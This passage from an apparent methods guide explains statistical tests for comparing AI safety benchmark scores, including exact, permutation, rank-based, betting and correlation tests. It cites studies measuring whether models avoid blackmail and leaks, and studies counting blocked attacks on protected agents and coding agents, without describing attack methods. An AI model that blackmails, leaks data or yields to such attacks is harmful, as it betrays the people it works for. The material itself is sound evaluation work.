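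Changing the scoring rule can reverse the sign of a correlation. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' audit, models judge whether recorded agent behavior is safe. Across the same 18 models, after adjusting for capability, the correlation between R-Judge scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.41 when the score was the share of safe records recognized, −0.46 when it was the share of unsafe records recognized, and +0.19 when it was the average of the two. A model that labels nearly every record unsafe does well on unsafe records and badly on safe ones, so the first two scores partly measure opposite tendencies.

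Wang and colleagues also tested how each of three safety scores correlated with each of three outside measures. Of the nine correlations, only one, 0.72, was significant. Multiplying its p-value of 0.0005 by nine gives about 0.005, so it would remain significant after correcting for the nine tests if the models were independent. They don't claim significance after correction, because they planned later stages of the study after seeing earlier results, and correcting for the nine tests in the final table doesn't account for that.

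## Tests that hold their error rate better, and what they cost

Researchers can replace the Welch and Pearson tests with methods that keep their error rates under weaker assumptions. Most of these methods lose some power, and a few test a different null hypothesis. None of them corrects for a biased judge; doing that requires human-scored responses.

### Pass-or-fail scores on separate prompts

Fisher's exact test applies when two models answer separate sets of prompts and each response passes or fails. Its null hypothesis is that both models have the same failure rate. The test treats the total number of failures as fixed. Under that hypothesis, those failures are equally likely to occur on any of the prompts, so counting gives the probability of each split between the two samples.

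In the earlier example, one model had 10 failures on 500 prompts and the other had none on 50. Ten failures spread at random over 550 prompts would split like this:

| Failures in the sample of 50 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 38.2% |
| 1 | 38.9% |
| 2 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 4.5% |
| 4 or more | 0.8% |

The two-sided p-value adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one. Here that includes every split except the one with a single failure in the small sample, so p is 0.61. The Welch test gives about 0.0015 on the same data because it treats the small sample's variance as zero.

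The error rate of Fisher's test never exceeds 5%, whatever the sample sizes and the failure rate. It is usually well below 5%, because failures come in whole numbers and few ways of splitting them between the two models are extreme enough for the test to reject. With ten failures in total, the test rejects only if at least four of them fall in the small sample. Averaged over all possible totals, its error rate in this example is about 2% if both models fail 2% of the time. With 50 prompts per model and the same failure rate, its error rate drops below 0.1%, because it takes six failures against none to reject, compared with four against none for the Welch test.

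Boschloo's test (1970) recovers some of the lost power. It uses Fisher's p-value only to rank the possible outcomes from most to least extreme. It then uses the binomial distribution to calculate the probability of an outcome at least as extreme as the observed one, for every failure rate the two models might share. The shared rate is unknown, so the test takes the largest of these probabilities as its p-value. The 5% guarantee still holds, and the p-value is never larger than Fisher's. With 50 prompts per model and five failures against none, Fisher's p is 0.056 and Boschloo's is below 0.05. The calculation is heavier than Fisher's but trivial on a modern computer.

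Logistic regression is a third option. It models the log-odds of failure, ln(p/(1−p)), as a constant plus an effect of which model answered. A likelihood-ratio test fits the regression with and without that effect, doubles the difference in log-likelihood, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In the example, the statistic is 1.92 and the p-value is 0.17. Curtis's simulations of rare genetic variants favored a test based on logistic regression. Logistic regression can also adjust for other variables, such as the type of harm.

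But this test is only approximate. Its error rate is about 2% with 500 prompts for one model, 50 for the other, and a failure rate of 2%. With 50 prompts per model and a failure rate of 4%, it is about 9%, because three failures against none is enough for a significant result. Researchers should also ignore the p-value that software prints next to the regression coefficient, because it is meaningless when one model never fails and the estimated coefficient is infinite.

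### Pass-or-fail scores on shared prompts

When both models answer the same prompts, McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which they disagree. Let b be the number of prompts that only model A fails and c the number that only model B fails. If the failure rates are equal, each disagreement is equally likely to be a failure by A or by B, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The exact version of the test computes its p-value from that distribution, and its error rate never exceeds 5% if the prompts are independent.

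Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, used this test to evaluate a protective layer of rules and code around AI agents. They ran five models in three domains, with 70 attacks per combination, and compared each attack's outcome with and without the protection. These are three of their results, with mid-p and Welch values calculated from the published counts:

| Model and domain | Attacks blocked only with protection | Attacks that succeeded only with protection | Exact McNemar p | Mid-p | Welch p |
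| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5, finance | 10 | 2 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.064 |
| Sonnet 4.6, file system | 7 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Sonnet 4.6, finance | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

In the first row, the Welch test misses a difference that McNemar's test detects, because the Welch test does not use the pairing. In the second row, the Welch p-value is the smallest of the three, partly because the protected agent had no failures, so its estimated variance was zero.

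The protection significantly reduced successful attacks in 13 of the 15 combinations. Li and colleagues also pooled all 15 and found 385 blocked attacks against 11 new successes, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁸. This p-value is too small because the pooled test treats the five models' outcomes as independent, even though the models were tested on the same attacks. The conclusion is still hardly in doubt, since blocked attacks outnumbered new successes 35 to 1.

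The exact test can't reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements, since five in the same direction give p = 2/32 = 0.0625. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed outcome, so five are enough (p = 0.031). In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions by calculating error rates over all possible outcomes. They recommend mid-p over the exact test, which they consider too conservative. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, also describes mid-p as often preferable in small and moderate samples. Unlike the exact test, mid-p doesn't guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. With exactly five disagreements, it rejects a true null hypothesis 6.25% of the time.

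### Permutation tests for graded scores

A permutation test of two means pools the scores, reassigns them to the two models at random and recalculates the difference in means. After thousands of reshuffles, the p-value is the share of differences at least as large as the observed one. If both models have the same score distribution, every reassignment is equally likely and the test is exact.

Equal means are not enough for this. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, work out the large-sample distribution of the reshuffled difference. Their result implies that when the means are equal, the true and reshuffled variances are approximately

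$$\text{true: } \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} \qquad\qquad \text{reshuffled: } \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_B}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_A}$$

Reshuffling in effect divides each model's variance by the other model's number of prompts. This gives the correct variance for the difference in means if the sample sizes or the variances are equal. Otherwise the test's error rate can be far from its nominal level. Suppose again that model A has 500 scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 and model B has 50 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The true variance is then about seven times the reshuffled one, and a nominal 5% test rejects about 46% of the time, much as Student's test does.

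The remedy is to divide the difference by an estimate of its standard error, which is called studentizing. The researcher calculates Welch's t for the original data and for every reshuffle, then compares the original value with the reshuffled ones. When the means are equal, both the true and the reshuffled distributions of t approach a standard normal distribution as the samples grow, so the error rate approaches 5%. Arnold Janssen proved this for means in 1997. Chung and Romano extended it to medians, variances and other quantities, and showed that the test is still exact in samples of any size if the two distributions are identical. In large samples, the studentized test also has the same power as the ordinary test against small differences. In a simulation in *Randomization Inference*, studentizing brought the error rate close to its nominal level when the groups differed in size and variance.

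The exact guarantee applies to pass-or-fail scores, because equal failure rates imply identical distributions. If one group has 10 failures in 500 prompts and the other has none in 50, the observed t is 3.19. But reshuffling the scores between the groups produces that same split 38% of the time, so the studentized permutation test gives p = 0.38.

A permutation test doesn't help with the steady model and the all-or-nothing model, which have equal means but different distributions. When the all-or-nothing model scores 0 on all 50 prompts, the pool contains fifty zeros and fifty small positive scores. Hardly any reshuffle separates the zeros from the positive scores as completely as the original grouping does, so the test rejects, and the error rate is still 36%.

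### Trimmed means and the Brunner-Munzel test

Some alternatives control their error rate better by comparing something other than ordinary means. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the lowest and highest scores, usually 20% at each end. To estimate its standard error, the researcher replaces each omitted score with the nearest score kept, calculates the variance of the resulting scores, and adjusts for the smaller number kept. Welch's method then works much as before, but the null hypothesis is that the two *trimmed* means are equal.

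*Effect of non-normality on test statistics for one-way independent groups designs* (Cribbie, Fiksenbaum and colleagues, 2012) compared tests on three or eight groups of 19 to 40 observations. The simulations included groups with differently shaped distributions, for example one normal and one strongly skewed, and variances up to nine times as large in one group as in another. Tests based on trimmed means controlled error rates best and had the most power when variances were unequal and some distributions were non-normal.

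Trimming is a poor choice for rare failures. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a model that fails less than 20% of the prompts has a trimmed failure rate of zero, the same as a model that never fails.

The Brunner-Munzel test compares individual scores instead of averages. Its null hypothesis is that a random score from model A is as likely to be above a random score from model B as below it. The test estimates the difference between those two probabilities by comparing every score from A with every score from B, then divides it by a standard error that allows the two distributions to differ. A permutation version recalculates this ratio each time the scores are reshuffled between the models, so it is exact when the distributions are identical and valid in large samples when they differ.

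Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, recommends the Brunner-Munzel test over the better-known Wilcoxon test, which requires identical distributions under the null hypothesis. Karch drew two normal samples with equal means and variances of 1 and 4, one sample twice as large as the other. The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis about 9% of the time, regardless of sample size. In Karch's simulations, the Brunner-Munzel test was almost always at least as powerful as the Wilcoxon test, with a small disadvantage only when the data were skewed and the groups unequal.

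The test suits ratings from 1 to 5 because it uses only their order. Karch gives an example with four levels of improvement after therapy and 10,000 patients per group. The Welch test gives p > 0.999 when the levels are coded 1, 2, 3 and 4, but p = 0.005 when the lowest level is coded 0 instead of 1. Comparing average harm ratings involves a similar choice whenever the gap between "harmless" and "slightly harmful" is arbitrary.

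The Brunner-Munzel test uses only the order of the scores, so it also ignores severity. The steady model's harm score is higher than the all-or-nothing model's on 98% of random pairs of prompts. With enough data, the test will therefore favor the model that occasionally does something very harmful. This result is correct as a comparison of which model more often scores higher, but the two models cause the same average harm.

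### Bounds that use only the 0-to-1 range

Hoeffding's inequality (1963) gives a margin of error that is valid at any sample size for every distribution of independent scores between 0 and 1. For one model's mean, the 95% margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

which is 0.19 with 50 prompts and 0.06 with 500. For the difference between two models on separate prompts, 1/n becomes 1/n_A + 1/n_B. A test that rejects equal means only if the difference exceeds this margin has an error rate of at most 5%, including for the steady and the all-or-nothing model.

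But the test has very low power. With 50 prompts per model, the difference must exceed 0.27 to be significant, and a difference of 0.02 can't be significant with fewer than about 9,200 prompts per model. The formula doesn't use the observed spread of the scores, so it has to allow for the largest variance possible on this scale, which is far larger than the true variance for a model that almost always scores 0.

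Newer methods adjust to the scores as they arrive. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops two of them, and *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) summarizes both. One, an empirical Bernstein method, replaces the worst-case variance with an estimate from the data. The other treats a hypothesis about the mean as a betting game.

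To test whether a model's true mean is m, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and chooses a bet λ before seeing each score x. The score multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(x − m). If the true mean is m, this factor is 1 on average, so the game is fair. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, as long as the bets can never make it negative. The researcher rejects m if the wealth reaches 20. The values of m that are not rejected form a confidence set.

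Suppose a model passes 50 prompts in a row, with each failure scored as 1, and the gambler bets the maximum on passes throughout. Each pass multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m), so it reaches 20 for every m above 5.8%, which rules out those failure rates. A one-sided Hoeffding bound on the same data rules out only failure rates above 17%. But this gambler would lose everything at the first failure. In practical versions, the gambler bets less, adjusts the bets to earlier scores and splits the money between bets in both directions, so the intervals are somewhat wider.

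When two models answer the same prompts, the gambler can bet on the differences between their scores, with m = 0 and λ between −1 and 1. For the steady and the all-or-nothing model, the difference is about 0.02 on each prompt where the all-or-nothing model scores 0, so each such prompt increases the gambler's wealth by at most about 2%. After 50 of these prompts the wealth is at most 2.7, so the test does not reject. Reaching 20 would take about 151 of them in a row, and a run that long has a probability of 4.7%.

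The guarantee holds even if the researcher checks the result after every prompt and stops as soon as it is significant, which would invalidate an ordinary t-test. But the result depends on the order of the prompts and on the betting rule, and the researcher has to fix that rule in advance. The method also usually has less power than a t-test when the t-test is well calibrated.

### Correlations

The ordinary permutation test of a correlation is exact only under independence. DiCiccio and Romano correct it by dividing r by an estimate of τ, the square root of the variance ratio:

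$$T=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,r}{\hat\tau}, \qquad \hat\tau^2=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2(y_i-\bar y)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

The researcher calculates T for the original data and for each reshuffle, and rejects the null hypothesis if the original value is extreme. The test is still exact when capability and safety are independent. In large samples it is also valid when they are uncorrelated but not independent. This requires finite fourth moments, which bounded scores always have. Unlike the rank-based normal transformation, the test leaves the null hypothesis about Pearson's correlation unchanged. Yu and Hutson apply the same correction to Spearman's correlation.

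Hutson (2019), in *A robust Pearson correlation test for a general point null*, proposed a bootstrap test that can also handle correlations other than zero. To test whether the correlation is ρ₀, the researcher:

1. Resamples the capability scores and the safety scores separately, with replacement, which breaks any link between them.
2. Standardizes both and calls the results U and V.
3. Replaces V with ρ₀U + √(1−ρ₀²)V, so that the correlation in the resampled population is ρ₀.
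4. Calculates the new sample correlation and rescales its distance from ρ₀ by the ratio of the original data's standard error to the new sample's.
5. Repeats this 500 or 1,000 times and compares the original r with the results.

The next table gives error rates for one-sided 5% tests of zero correlation, from 10,000 simulated samples per setting. The first test in each group uses Fisher's z-transformation and is nearly equivalent to the Pearson test here. Hutson took the studentized permutation results from DiCiccio and Romano's 2017 paper.

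| Data | Test | n = 10 | n = 25 | n = 50 | n = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Fisher z | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| | Studentized permutation | 4.7% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| | Bootstrap | 5.3% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Sum and difference of two heavy-tailed variables | Fisher z | 11.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% | 19.0% |
| | Studentized permutation | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| | Bootstrap | 4.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
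| Points spread evenly over a circle | Fisher z | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| | Studentized permutation | 6.7% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| | Bootstrap | 5.7% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% |

The error rates of both new tests stay within Bradley's band of 2.5% to 7.5% throughout, while the Fisher z test's error rate moves further from 5% as the heavy-tailed samples grow. The bootstrap test's error rates also stayed between about 4% and 7% at true correlations of 0.3 and 0.6. That result is less informative, because Hutson generated those data with the same formula that the test uses in step 3. The theory behind the bootstrap test also assumes continuous data, so it doesn't cover a benchmark on which many models have identical perfect scores.

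Reshuffling or resampling matters in small panels, because comparing T directly with a normal distribution instead gave error rates of about 10% with 10 observations and 6% to 7% with 25. In *PermCor*, an R package for these tests, Fang, Yu and Hutson say that this shortcut generally needs more than 200 observations.

Hutson's bootstrap test is modestly less powerful than the Pearson test. On normal data with a true correlation of 0.6, it detected the correlation 48% of the time with 10 observations, compared with 56% for the Pearson test. With 25 observations, it did so 92% of the time, compared with 94%. Hutson also applied the tests to lactate levels in the blood and spinal fluid of 13 patients, about as many observations as some published panels of AI models contain. The correlation was 0.57, and the one-sided p-value was 0.020 with Fisher's z, 0.063 with the studentized permutation test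 and 0.077 with the bootstrap test.

### Resampling whole developers

All of these correlation tests treat models as independent. To allow for developers who contribute several similar models, a researcher can resample whole developers. With eight developers in a panel, the researcher draws eight with replacement in each round, includes all of a developer's models each time that developer is drawn, and recalculates the correlation. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval, and the test rejects zero correlation if the interval excludes zero. This accounts for similarity among a developer's models, however strong, because those models always stay together.

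The guarantee is approximate and depends on the number of developers, not the number of models. With eight developers, a draw contains about five different ones on average and leaves out any given developer 34% of the time. If the correlation comes largely from one developer, the interval mostly reflects how often that developer is drawn.

The interval also tends to be too narrow. In the simple case of a mean of independent, normally distributed developer averages, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 89% of the time with eight developers and 85% with five, so the corresponding tests have error rates of about 11% and 15%. The interval that Wang and colleagues obtained from eight developers may therefore still be too narrow.

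Averaging each developer's models and running a permutation test on the averages avoids this approximation, but it leaves very few data points. It also tests only whether developers with more capable models have safer ones, and cannot detect a trend within a developer's own models.

### Coarse p-values with few units

With few units, an exact test can produce only a handful of p-values. If a researcher compares two systems on n matched pairs, the data under the null hypothesis are one of 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of wins and losses. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2ⁿ:

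| Untied pairs | Smallest two-sided p |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 0.0020 |

In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit when they tested security instructions for coding agents. They compared their defense with five others on eight families of malware, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between matched pairs by size. After correcting for five comparisons, they needed a p-value below 0.01 for a significant result. With eight families, they could get one only if their defense did better on every family.

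Ties made a significant result impossible in some comparisons. When two defenses both reduced a family's harm score to zero, the test discarded that pair, and with only seven pairs left, the p-value can't fall below about 0.016. Of the 60 comparisons on malware generation, 29 were not significant, and 13 of those had fewer than eight untied pairs. In 11 of the 13, the new defense did better on every family that wasn't tied. Wu and colleagues report this limit and give effect sizes alongside the p-values, so readers can tell these cases from comparisons that showed no consistent difference.

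The same thing happens when models are the units. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the instructions on six models, and one did better on five of them (p = 0.094). Even doing better on all six would have given p = 0.031, which would not be significant after correction for a second test. Permutation tests of a correlation have a similar limit. With four models there are only 24 pairings, so without ties the smallest two-sided p-value for a rank correlation is 0.083, and no result can be significant at the 5% level.
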